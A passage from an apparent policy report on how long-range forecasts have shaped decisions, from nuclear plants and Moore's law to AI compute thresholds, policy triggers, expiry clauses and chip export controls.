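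Hospitals kept training radiologists. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions that year and that vacancy rates had never been higher. Radiologists had become the second-highest-paid medical specialists in the country, although regulators had already approved more than 700 AI products for radiology. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists put the shortage at 29% of the workforce needed in 2024.

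Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had been thinking only of reading images. AI systems have matched radiologists at this in many studies. But reading images takes up only part of a radiologist's day, systems that do well on one hospital's scans may do worse on another's, and doctors order more scans as scanning gets faster. Forecasting what AI could do was therefore not enough to predict how many radiologists hospitals would need.

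The forecast did little harm because the people who decide how many radiologists to train ignored it. American hospitals take on more than 1,000 radiology trainees a year, so if they had stopped for five years, as advised, they would now have over 5,000 fewer radiologists in a workforce of roughly 40,000. They couldn't have corrected the mistake quickly, since a new doctor needs about five years of training to become a radiologist. Training too many would have done much less harm, because a surplus radiologist can still practise or move to other medical work.

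Some individuals did act on the forecast. In a national survey of Canadian medical students published in 2019, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first said that worries about AI had put them off. Those students may have lost a career that suited them, but hospitals filled the places with others. One hospital can ignore a wrong forecast without affecting the rest, but if a ministry that sets training numbers for a whole country had made the same mistake, it would have caused a national shortage.

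### Moore's law as a shared target

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on the most economical chip had doubled about every year. He forecast that this would continue for ten years, which implied growth from about 64 components to about 65,000. In 1975 he predicted that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. Chip makers roughly kept to that pace for decades.

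Chip companies kept to the forecast pace partly because they had agreed to try. A chip factory needs lenses, chemicals, testing machines and design software from many different suppliers, and an improvement in one is of little use until the others catch up. From 1992 the American industry published a roadmap setting out what each part of the process would have to achieve and by when, and companies in Europe and Asia later joined it. A lens maker could then spend years on a new machine with some confidence that the chemicals for it would be ready at the same time. Competition also helped, since a company that expected its rivals to be on schedule could not risk being late. In the late 1990s, companies moved faster than the roadmap had predicted.

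Chip makers and suppliers created value by agreeing on a date, even if the date was somewhat wrong. If they had expected only slow progress, each might have invested less, and progress would probably have been slower. In the harmful case in Morris and Shin's model, by contrast, one company's gain from matching others is another's loss.

The industry also handled its forecast carefully. The roadmap was written by engineers whose companies would lose money if it was wrong. They revised it every year or two and marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to reach. When companies began to miss the two-year pace in the 2010s, they paid for delays but did not have to abandon half-built factories. They stopped publishing the roadmap in 2016.

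The target's effect on the pace is as hard to measure as the other effects in these cases. Companies would have had a reason to shrink transistors even without a forecast, because transistors became cheaper and faster as they shrank. The shared schedule better explains how so many firms kept the same pace than why progress was possible.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Could people reverse the commitment? | Did doubts reach the people deciding? | Did forecasters revise it? | Who gained from it? |
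|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Hardly: they had borrowed $2.25 billion before stopping | Seattle's council heard them; the 88 utilities got little help in judging them | Every year, always downwards | The Supply System and utilities that wanted their own plants |
| Missile gap | Partly: budgets came yearly, but missiles lasted for decades | Yes, as dissents in both directions, though Kent's note stayed in a drawer | Yes, sharply, in 1961 | The Air Force, Kennedy's campaign and, for a time, Khrushchev |
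| Responses to Japan | Mostly: agencies paid in stages | Yes | Japan's ministry fell short of its goals by 1992 | Computer researchers and firms that received grants |
| Lighthill report | Partly: money returned after ten years, but some people did not | Yes, printed beside the report | The government changed course in 1983 | A council looking for savings |
| Radiologists | Little to reverse | Yes, from radiologists | Hinton narrowed it in 2025 | Perhaps sellers of medical AI |
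| Moore's law | Mostly: companies adjusted each new generation of chips | Yes, marked in red | Every year or two | Chip makers, suppliers and customers |

The size of the error does not explain the size of the harm. The agencies overestimated the Soviet force by a factor of about ten, while the power forecasters overestimated use in 1980–81 by at most 23%. But the utilities had signed contracts that obliged them to pay for the plants whether or not they needed the power.

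Revised forecasts helped only when someone could still act on them. The Supply System kept selling bonds for four years while the regional forecast fell. McNamara received the new estimate of Soviet missiles before he had settled his five-year plan, so he could use it to refuse missiles that the military services wanted.

In every case somebody had doubts at the time, and a decision maker who asked would probably have heard some. The cases differed in whether anyone had to answer those doubts. Seattle's officials commissioned their study because a lawsuit forced them to. Bonneville could set its consultants' findings aside because, as the GAO noted, it had no direct financial interest in plants 4 and 5. If the forecast was wrong, the utilities and the bondholders would lose money first. When an AI company forecasts rapid progress while raising money, or a campaign group forecasts disaster,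 an official can likewise ask who would be harmed if the forecast is wrong. Having something to gain doesn't make a forecaster wrong. Moore gained a great deal from his forecast, but his company also had to build the chips.

### What these cases cannot show

Famous forecasts are mostly bad ones, because an expensive mistake makes a better story than a sensible plan. Suppose governments acted on 100 technology forecasts and 20 were wrong. If historians wrote about half of the wrong ones and one in twenty of the right ones, their readers would find ten failures and four successes, and might conclude that 71% of such forecasts were wrong. The cases here, apart from Moore's law, are an even more extreme sample because they all involve wrong forecasts, so they can show how harm happens but not how often.

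These cases also can't show exactly how much harm a forecast did. Historians can find records of what people spent after hearing it, but not of what policy would have cost without it. For plants 4 and 5, the loss due to the forecast could be close to zero if the utilities would have extended the same straight line themselves, or close to the whole $2.25 billion if they would have waited. Historians also disagree about how much difference forecasts made to McNamara's missiles and Lighthill's cuts. The extra missile factory capacity proved unnecessary, but it may have been sensible insurance in 1961.

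Harm from having no forecast, or from one that was too low, leaves fewer records. According to NREL, by the early 1990s American utilities had cut their demand forecasts so far that actual demand exceeded them, and had begun to raise the forecasts again. No default followed, and no regulator spent years taking testimony about the low forecasts. Historians can seldom find records of a factory that was built elsewhere because the local utility had no power to spare, or of a treatment that arrived five years late because a funding council expected nothing from the research.

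Choosing the forecasts before knowing how they turned out would give fairer evidence. An agency could list every long-range forecast it received in a given year, record what it planned to do without each one, and review the whole list ten years later. Rosenzweig and Udry could estimate the value of monsoon forecasts to Indian farmers because they had data on both failed and successful forecasts, and on farmers who had reason to ignore them all. Nobody has a comparable record for technology forecasts in government.

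## Choosing a commitment that survives a wrong forecast

The 88 utilities that signed for nuclear plants 4 and 5 in 1976 needed to know how much electricity their customers would use a decade later, because the contracts gave them no way to change course. A utility that could add supply in small steps would have needed a good forecast for only the next few years. Millner and Heyen built an economic model to study this difference and found that when people can adjust a decision as news arrives, short-range predictions can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even if adjusting is expensive.

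In the model, a decision maker sets some quantity in every period, such as a tax rate or a factory's output. The best level keeps moving, and she doesn't know where it will go. She faces one cost for missing the best level and another for changing her own. Each cost rises with the square of the miss or the change, so a change of 10 made all at once costs ten times as much as ten changes of 1. Early warning lowers her costs by letting her adjust gradually. In each period she gets new forecasts for every later period.

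Her best choice is a weighted average of her current level and the levels she expects to need now and in each later period. The weights on the needed levels shrink by the same proportion with each period ahead. Suppose a change is three times as bad as a miss of the same size, a ratio Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and each period counts for 95% as much as the one before. Their formula then puts 58% of the weight on her current level, 19% on the level she needs now, 11% on the next period and 6% on the one after. Periods ten or more steps ahead get about 0.1% combined.

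Those weights alone don't determine which forecasts are most worth improving, because people know least about distant periods, so a little information about them might help more. When Millner and Heyen first measured the value of a small gain in accuracy at each range, ignoring how forecasts interact, long-range gains were often worth more. They then gave the decision maker a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among all the ranges. She put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten, even with very high adjustment costs. Later short-range forecasts can correct the errors in an old long-range one before they do much damage.

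A period in the model is the time between forecast updates, and the decision maker can act in every period. If an agency can revise its rules only every two years, four periods last eight years, which is much of the span of a typical AI timeline. Such an agency may gain more from revising its rules faster than from a better forecast.

### When adjusting comes too late

Some decisions can't be changed later. AEA's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops two months after planting if the weather turns out wrong for the ones they chose. Similarly, an AI developer that lets anyone download a dangerous model can't take the copies back.

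Other decisions take so long to carry out that a short-range forecast arrives too late. Economists may be able to see job losses as they begin, but Sarma and colleagues point out that retraining programmes, benefits that workers can carry between jobs, and money for extra unemployment insurance all take years of legislative and administrative work. A government that starts this work when the losses appear will leave workers without help until it is finished.

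AI may also change faster than a government can respond. If the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete kept doubling every three months, a rule that took two years to write would take effect when models could handle tasks 256 times as long as when drafting began. At the slower long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would still be about 11 times as long.

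Millner and Heyen name two more limits of their model. Their decision maker loses the same amount whether she is too high or too low, but a government that prepares five years late for a dangerous capability may lose far more than one that prepares five years early. She also can't influence the thing she is adapting to, so they think the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than it suits the world deciding how much to emit. By the same reasoning, it suits a school system adapting to AI better than a government that can slow the leading developers down.

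### What waiting is worth, and what it costs

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked how to decide on an irreversible project. The article introduced what economists now call option value or quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) restates the model for a piece of land that someone can develop now or later but can never restore.

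The agency choosing between a two-year and a ten-year call-centre contract faces the same kind of choice. In invented numbers, the longer contract saves it 10 in the first two years, and staff then cost 50 over the remaining eight. With the shorter contract, the agency can choose again after two years between staff at 50 and an AI system. The AI system is equally likely to cost 20 or 90, and the agency will know which before it chooses. An official who compares only the average costs, 50 for staff and 55 for AI, signs the longer contract to save 10. But if the agency waits, it will use AI if AI costs 20 and staff if AI costs 90, for an average cost of 35. Waiting therefore saves an average of 15 on the later years, which is more than the 10 it gives up.

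For the land, with B the benefit in the second period, the option value is

E[max(B if developed, B if preserved)] − max(E[B if developed], E[B if preserved])

where E means the average over what might happen. This is the comparison in Good's theorem again, so it can't be negative. Fisher explains that the option to postpone has value only because people expect to learn something by waiting and can still act on it. If the agency learned nothing about AI in two years, it would hire staff at 50 after all, having lost the 10.

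Waiting is also a commitment if the harm is permanent. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) describes two kinds of irreversibility. A power company can't recover the money it spends on equipment to cut pollution, which is a reason to wait. Pollution that stays in the air or destroys a forest can't be undone either, which is a reason to act sooner.

Pindyck calculates how much the first effect can matter. In the simplest version of his model, the harm done by each unit of pollution drifts at random, and the government can pay once to end all emissions. If the harm has no trend but typically varies by 20% a year, and the government discounts the future at 4% a year, it should wait until the harm is twice the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would favour acting. But he also reports the economist Charles Kolstad's result that a government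 that expects to learn quickly should allow less pollution at first if pollution is permanent and adopting the policy involves no unrecoverable cost. When the policy's cost and the pollution are both irreversible, uncertainty could favour acting either sooner or later.

AI policy has the same tension. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench weak rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to harm. Neither irreversible outcome is worse in every case, so an official has to estimate how bad each would be.

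Jewson, Scher and Messori (2020), in *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast*, add a second date to the cost-loss model. Their example is an organiser who can cancel Saturday's event cheaply on Thursday, or wait for Friday's better forecast and pay more to cancel then. She should cancel on Thursday if the Thursday price is below

(chance she would cancel on Friday × Friday's price) + (chance she would go ahead × chance of bad weather if she does × the loss)

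Suppose the government in the running example can prepare now for 20 or wait a year to hear from the good forecasters. Jewson and colleagues assume that the event can't happen during the wait, but an AI capability might arrive in that time. Suppose it has a 30% chance of arriving within five years, including a 6% chance in the first year. If preparing still costs 20 next year, waiting costs 15.5 on average, which is less than preparing now. If preparing would cost more than about 33 next year, it is better to prepare now. Waiting for the weak forecasters would cost 24.1 on average, more than preparing now, even if the price stayed at 20.

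### Three policies and three arrival dates

A government could build some capacity now, such as expert staff, testing laboratories and legal powers, and expand its rules later if a trigger occurs. A trigger is an observable event, named in advance, that starts a planned action or a review.

The table compares the three policies when a dangerous capability arrives in 3, 10 or 25 years. The numbers are all invented and include the cost of the policy and any damage from the capability. The figure in brackets is the regret, or how much worse the policy did than the best choice for that date.

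| Policy | Arrives in 3 years | Arrives in 10 years | Arrives in 25 years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rules now | 30 (0) | 45 (15) | 70 (70) | 70 |
| Build capacity, expand on a trigger | 45 (15) | 30 (0) | 25 (25) | 25 |
| Wait | 100 (70) | 50 (20) | 0 (0) | 70 |

Full rules do badly if the capability is 25 years away, because companies comply for decades with rules written for a danger that hasn't arrived. Waiting does badly if the capability is three years away. Building capacity is the best choice only if the capability is ten years away, but its regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best choice, is never more than 25. An official who wants to limit her largest regret would choose it without using a forecast.

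An official who trusts a forecast would choose the commitment with the lowest average cost. The next table gives the averages for three sets of probabilities, each listed in order of arrival date.

| Probabilities of 3, 10 and 25 years | Full rules now | Capacity and trigger | Wait | Capacity if the trigger fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | **37** | 40 | 80 | 64.5 |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 52 | **31** | 40 | 38 |
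| 0.05, 0.15, 0.8 | 64.3 | 26.8 | **12.5** | 28.5 |

Each policy has the lowest figure (in bold) under one set, so a good forecast can help. But if the middle set is right, an official who believes the top set will choose full rules and end up with 52 instead of 31, so the forecast is worth −21 to her. If she believes the bottom set, she will wait and end up with 40, so the forecast is worth −9.

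In the last column, the trigger fails if the capability arrives in three years, perhaps because nobody runs the test or the minister ignores the result. The capacity policy then costs 80 for that date, and its largest regret doubles to 50, which is still below 70. It is still the cheapest for the middle set of probabilities, but only by 2. When the trigger works, the capacity policy beats full rules unless the chance of a three-year arrival exceeds the chance of a ten-year arrival plus three times the chance of a 25-year arrival.

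A real forecast shows how demanding that condition is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord divides one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term. It gives a 28% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. If we treat these roughly as a 28% chance of arrival in three years, 48% in ten and 24% in 25, the expected loss is 46.8 for full rules, 33 for capacity and 52 for waiting. Capacity, the middle policy, does best by a wide margin, even though Kokotajlo is well known for expecting AI to advance quickly. His group has since moved the forecast earlier.

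These results depend on the invented costs, and limiting the largest regret ignores probability. If the capability has an 80% chance of being 25 years away, the average cost to an official is about 14 higher if she builds capacity than if she waits. She may think protection against a three-year arrival is worth the extra cost, but she should be aware of it when she decides.

### Sorting policies by how much they depend on a date

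Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives from those that make sense only under a particular timeline. The first group includes hiring technical experts, learning to test AI systems, tracking trends in their abilities and setting up forums for countries to coordinate. In the second group, strict near-term safety requirements assume a short timeline, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs assumes a long one. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to state such assumptions openly and to plan when to reconsider them.

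They also match each kind of policy with the evidence that should prompt it.

| Kind of policy | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | When a model demonstrates a dangerous ability | The danger exists before anyone sells the model |
| Research, training and infrastructure | Continuously | They take years to pay off, and stopping and starting wastes money |
| Help for workers | When job losses or wage changes appear, with the programmes already built | Economic effects are measurable, but programmes take years to set up |

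They describe harms from both too little and too much preparation. If AI arrives early and governments are unprepared, developers may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and everyone will see who failed to act. If governments prepare too much, the harms are harder to see. Large companies can afford to comply with rules that small ones can't, restrictions may hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the research that people never began. Sarma and colleagues warn that a small chance of catastrophe can justify almost any precaution if people push the argument far enough.

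They don't choose between the two sides, and recommend looking for actions that do reasonably well whichever is right. On security, however, they say governments should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building a testing system too early. That argument is convincing for testing, which is fairly cheap. It doesn't justify assuming a short timeline for a costly restriction, because they compare being unprepared only with building a testing system too early.

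Deciding which capacities to build is difficult too, because planners tend to prepare for one expected crisis. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not allow for people spreading Covid-19 without symptoms. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) suggests rating each capacity against many deliberately varied scenarios. Its pilot considered four kinds of threat: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

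Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every priority a government might have. But when only measures that would stop a crisis outright counted, the ability to contain AI systems already in use ranked first. These ratings are tentative, since the team rated only 13 of its 65 capacities, each at most twice. Building a little of everything may be risky, because in some scenarios where people lose control of AI, 12 of the 13 capacities had no substitute, so one gap could ruin the whole response.

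### Writing a trigger

Several AI developers already use triggers, which they call if-then commitments. For example, a developer promises to add certain safeguards if tests show that a model can help novices make biological or chemical weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings or that they couldn't rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

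A trigger can work as intended, but only for the dangers it covers. In April 2026 OpenAI classified its GPT-5.5 model as "High" risk for cyberattacks and introduced extra safeguards, as its policy required. That month, Anthropic released Mythos Preview, which completed a hacking test in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that this triggered nothing in Anthropic's safety policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks.

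Sarma and colleagues caution against "trip wires" that would start a response automatically. They want triggers to prompt a reassessment instead, because thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and outgrown tests that researchers expected to last for years, and governments didn't change policy dramatically in response.

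One trigger Sarma and colleagues suggest is the moment when AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own. If "several weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, and succeeding half the time is enough, then starting from the 12-hour tasks of February 2026, models would reach the threshold by about October 2026 at the recent pace, or about September 2027 at the long-run pace. Requiring success nine times out of ten would delay the trigger further. Sarma and colleagues don't give a success rate, so a ministry using their wording could argue about whether the trigger had already occurred.

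A better trigger states what someone will measure, who will measure it, what result counts, who must respond and by when. It might read:

If the national testing institute finds that any model on sale completes at least half of the institute's 80-hour software tasks in each of two rounds of testing a month apart, the minister will bring the licensing rules into force within 60 days or publish her reasons for not doing so.

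Because of the caution about automatic responses, the last clause lets the minister decide that the circumstances call for something else, but it doesn't let her quietly do nothing. Mengesha and colleagues add that a government needs to settle beforehand who will act, and with what legal authority, staff and money. The rules in the example must therefore already be law, with only the date left to set.

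Setting a trigger requires a forecast of how quickly the danger will follow. Suppose, hypothetically, that models become dangerous when they can complete a month's work, about 167 hours, and the institute needs a year to expand. If task length doubles every seven months, a trigger at 51 hours leaves enough time. If it doubles every three months, the trigger must be at about 10 hours, which models had already passed by February 2026, so the government should start expanding the institute at once. A trigger replaces a forecast of the date with a forecast of the warning time, which is usually shorter and easier to check, but that forecast can still be wrong.

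Triggers also fail when the test stops being useful, as popular AI tests often do within two years of release, or when the people bound by the trigger can loosen it. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes a provision that lets a developer lower its required safeguards if a rival passes the same threshold without them. The developers' promises would then weaken when the danger was greatest. A government that depends on company tests should keep the power to run its own.

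### Review dates and expiry clauses

A scheduled review catches changes that nobody thought to name in a trigger. A named official must compare the forecast and the policy's assumptions with what has happened, then keep, change or end the policy. The review should come before the next large payment or renewal, because the Northwest's forecasters revised their figures every year while the Supply System went on selling bonds. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if AI with sweeping effects appeared in the late 2020s. Reviews fail when the office that runs a policy judges it alone, so someone whom a mistake would harm should take part.

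An expiry clause goes further and ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends building revision and rollback into AI policies from the outset, because early rules can set a course that is hard to correct later. In the table of three policies, full rules cost 70 if the capability is 25 years away. If letting them expire after ten years cut that cost to 40, their largest regret would also fall from 70 to 40. That is higher than the 25 from building capacity with a trigger that works, but lower than the 50 if the trigger fails. A government that doubts its ability to respond to triggers could reasonably choose full rules with an expiry date.

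Expiry clauses can end rules that people still want, and can fail to end rules that were meant to be temporary. The US Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004, ten years after passing it, although many people still wanted it. In 2006 it made permanent most of the Patriot Act surveillance powers that it had meant to expire. Companies may also put off complying with a rule that will soon end. An expiry date makes most sense for a costly restriction based on a doubtful forecast, and less sense for a cheap testing laboratory, whose experts would be hard to rehire after a lapse.

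### Betting on one forecast

AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *Powerless Predictions* (2025) that hedging can leave groups with no influence. Leicht thinks groups usually influence AI policy only during brief openings, such as the period after the first major misuse of AI or the first widely noticed job losses. A group can use an opening only if it already has suitable allies, proposals and a reputation for caring about the issue. A group that expects job losses should spend years working with trade unions, while one that expects a security crisis needs different allies. Leicht therefore wants each group to commit most of its work to one narrow prediction, even though a wrong one could leave it nearly obsolete.

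He argues that the field can be robust if different groups make different bets. Suppose three openings are equally likely and only one will occur. A specialist has a 50% chance of succeeding if the opening it prepared for occurs and no chance otherwise, while a group that hedges has a 10% chance whichever opening occurs. Three specialists who prepare for different openings have a 50% chance that one of them succeeds, compared with 27% for three hedgers. But if all three specialists prepare for the same opening, the chance falls to 29%. The case for betting therefore depends on groups following different forecasts, but AI forecasters and the policy groups close to them often share friends, funders and sources.

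This argument doesn't easily apply to governments. If an advocacy group bets wrongly, another may be ready to take its place, but a country has only one finance ministry. Officials can still use part of Leicht's advice by drafting laws in advance for several kinds of crisis, since drafting takes few resources and they may have only weeks to act once a crisis begins.

The dispute over *AI 2027* raised a more basic objection to hedging. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) urged people not to base important decisions on weak models, and to prefer plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Defenders of acting on flawed models replied that doing nothing is also a bet, and that most people were reacting too little to AI. They also doubted that robust plans always exist. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might try to influence the current government, while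 someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert, and a person who tries to do both may do neither well.

The table of three policies can illustrate this objection. If building capacity cost 60, 48 and 50 for the three dates instead of 45, 30 and 25, it would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 50. But a government that chose full rules with a 70% chance and waiting with a 30% chance would have expected costs of 51, 46.5 and 49, lower for every date. So whatever the probabilities of the three dates, either full rules or waiting would cost less on average than building capacity. An official who chose building capacity because it felt safe would be making a mistake, and even a rough forecast would help her choose between the other two.

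Whether to hedge therefore depends on whether a good middle policy exists. Testing laboratories and expert staff are useful for many possible AGI arrival dates, but someone choosing a career may have no equivalent. The defenders' reply also works better for reversible choices. They point out that a student who leaves university to work on AI safety can recover if AGI comes late, which was not true of the utilities that signed for plants 4 and 5. Anyone who calls a plan robust has already judged, at least roughly, which futures are likely enough to plan for.

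Ord advises people to spread their probability for when AI will transform the world over many years. His own median is 2038, with an 80% chance that it happens between 3 and 100 years from now. He warns officials against picking whichever date they like because experts find it credible, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He also warns them against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since he expects it to last until the change arrives. If he is right, officials would gain little by waiting for a better AI timeline, though waiting for a particular test result may still be worthwhile.

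Ord recommends putting more effort into preparing for transformative AI to arrive early than the probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for that case. But he also defends work that takes years to produce results. He thinks transformative AI has about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that needs five years, such as writing a book, keeps about 80% of its expected value.

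Leicht thinks AI policy organisations spread themselves too thinly, while Ord suspects that the AI policy community may already be betting too heavily on AI arriving early. Both could be right if many groups spread their work across issues but assume the same short timeline. A funder could then ask each group which arrival date its work assumes, and support some groups whose work would be useful only if AI took longer.

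## Testing four AI policy decisions

Governments have used long-range forecasts to decide which AI models to regulate, which countries may buy advanced chips, how much electricity to provide for data centres, and how to prepare workers for automation. By late 2026 there is enough evidence to ask how accurate those forecasts have been and whether officials would have chosen differently without them.

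### Computing-power thresholds

Legislators who wanted to identify the most dangerous AI models early chose to measure the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities". Its developer must then assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first such threshold in force, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024). President Trump revoked the order. California's threshold is 10^26 operations.

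Training computation harms nobody by itself, so a law that sets a fixed compute threshold relies on a forecast that heavily trained models will be the dangerous ones for as long as the law lasts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the EU threshold: that someone can measure or report training computation reliably, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will stay useful as the field advances.

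There were good reasons for this choice. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that regulators can count computation, detect it and deny people access to it, because few companies make the chips. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes, citing the Act, that developers also plan large training runs well ahead. They therefore know beforehand whether they will cross the threshold, though nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists.

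Two opposing trends have since weakened the link. Developers have increased the computation used in the largest training runs four- to fivefold a year, so it grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold roughly every 18 months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about twice the EU's threshold in 2023, and that training Grok-3 took 46 times the threshold in 2025. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that it could not rule out.

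Meanwhile, researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026. No DeepSeek model is on Epoch AI's list, although the Chinese company's R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model in January 2025.

The EU's AI Act is aimed at models that match "the most advanced" ones, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, but its threshold now covers too many models for that purpose. If the concern is a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon, the threshold covers too few, because ever smaller training runs can produce that ability.

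Developers can also make models more capable without much more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a leading model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model into a larger one, and using far more computation each time the model answers. The EU's threshold does not count the computation used to answer, which is becoming more important. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

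In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models the thresholds would cover. They projected that the world's AI computation would grow about fourfold a year, assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
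|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a steadier number of new models, 14 to 16 a year. But as the largest run grew, older models would fall below the threshold and no longer be subject to the rules, even if they could still help someone make a weapon.

The original forecast looks worse when judged by the number of models than by the number of companies. In a statement in *AI Act Documents*, drafters of the safety chapter in the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, not all of which sell in the EU.

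#### How each law can change its number

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can also designate a smaller model individually. Legislators therefore expected the threshold to become outdated, and they called it an "initial threshold" in the recital.

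The Commission has been slow to use this power. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. The Commission made a review one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, with tens more models about to cross the threshold, it had not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict access to them and fine their makers up to 3% of turnover, powers described in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*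 (Stan, 2026).

California's legislators passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes amendments that would have let a state body redefine the covered models from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", and made his own forecast that smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. *Powerless Predictions* lists the growing imprecision of such thresholds among the causes of the veto, and blames the bill's supporters for not anticipating this.

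Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation used to run the model. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's technology department must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it.

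The main difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have required developers to have safeguards against catastrophe, under a new state board, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Penalties under SB 53 run up to $1 million per violation. Brookings describes it as a transparency-first approach meant to build the evidence for later rules. A doubtful forecast can justify a requirement that costs developers little, even when it can't justify an expensive one.

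SB 53 defines an accident as catastrophic if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose that complying costs $5 million per model and would prevent a $1 billion accident. The cost-loss ratio is then 0.005, so an official should exempt a model only if its chance of causing such an accident is below one in 200. The decision is clear for the leading models but could be close for a model two years behind them, and the number of operations used to train that model is a poor guide to its risk.

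Without the thresholds, legislators would probably have imposed the duties on every general-purpose model, at great cost to small firms, or waited to judge each model after release. The thresholds have probably worked slightly better than either policy would have. They covered roughly the right companies at low cost, and governments can change them. The evidence is still limited, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months.

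Newsom's objection is the most serious challenge to that verdict. A threshold does harm if officials assume that models below it are safe. The EU can designate a dangerous small model, whereas California only encourages developers to report incidents involving one. The EU's threshold is also less reversible than it looks if the Commission doesn't use its power to revise it. The Commission could keep the current threshold and add a higher tier, as the Centre for Future Generations proposes. That would concentrate inspectors on the largest models without exempting the smaller ones that the current threshold covers.

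### Export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and machines for making them, to China without a licence. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in such technologies was no longer enough, and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. Officials were betting that computing power would largely decide who had the strongest AI, that Chinese firms could not replace the chips soon, and that AI would become vital to national power before those firms could replace them.

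The Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world in January 2025 through the diffusion rule. Close allies could buy chips freely, while around 120 other countries faced caps, initially equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each by 2027, with exceptions for approved companies. Exporters would also have needed licences to send abroad the files that make up the most capable closed models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kumar and Manning's forecast of up to 148 such models by 2028 suggests that this threshold would soon have been outdated, although the rule exempted any closed model weaker than the best freely downloadable one.

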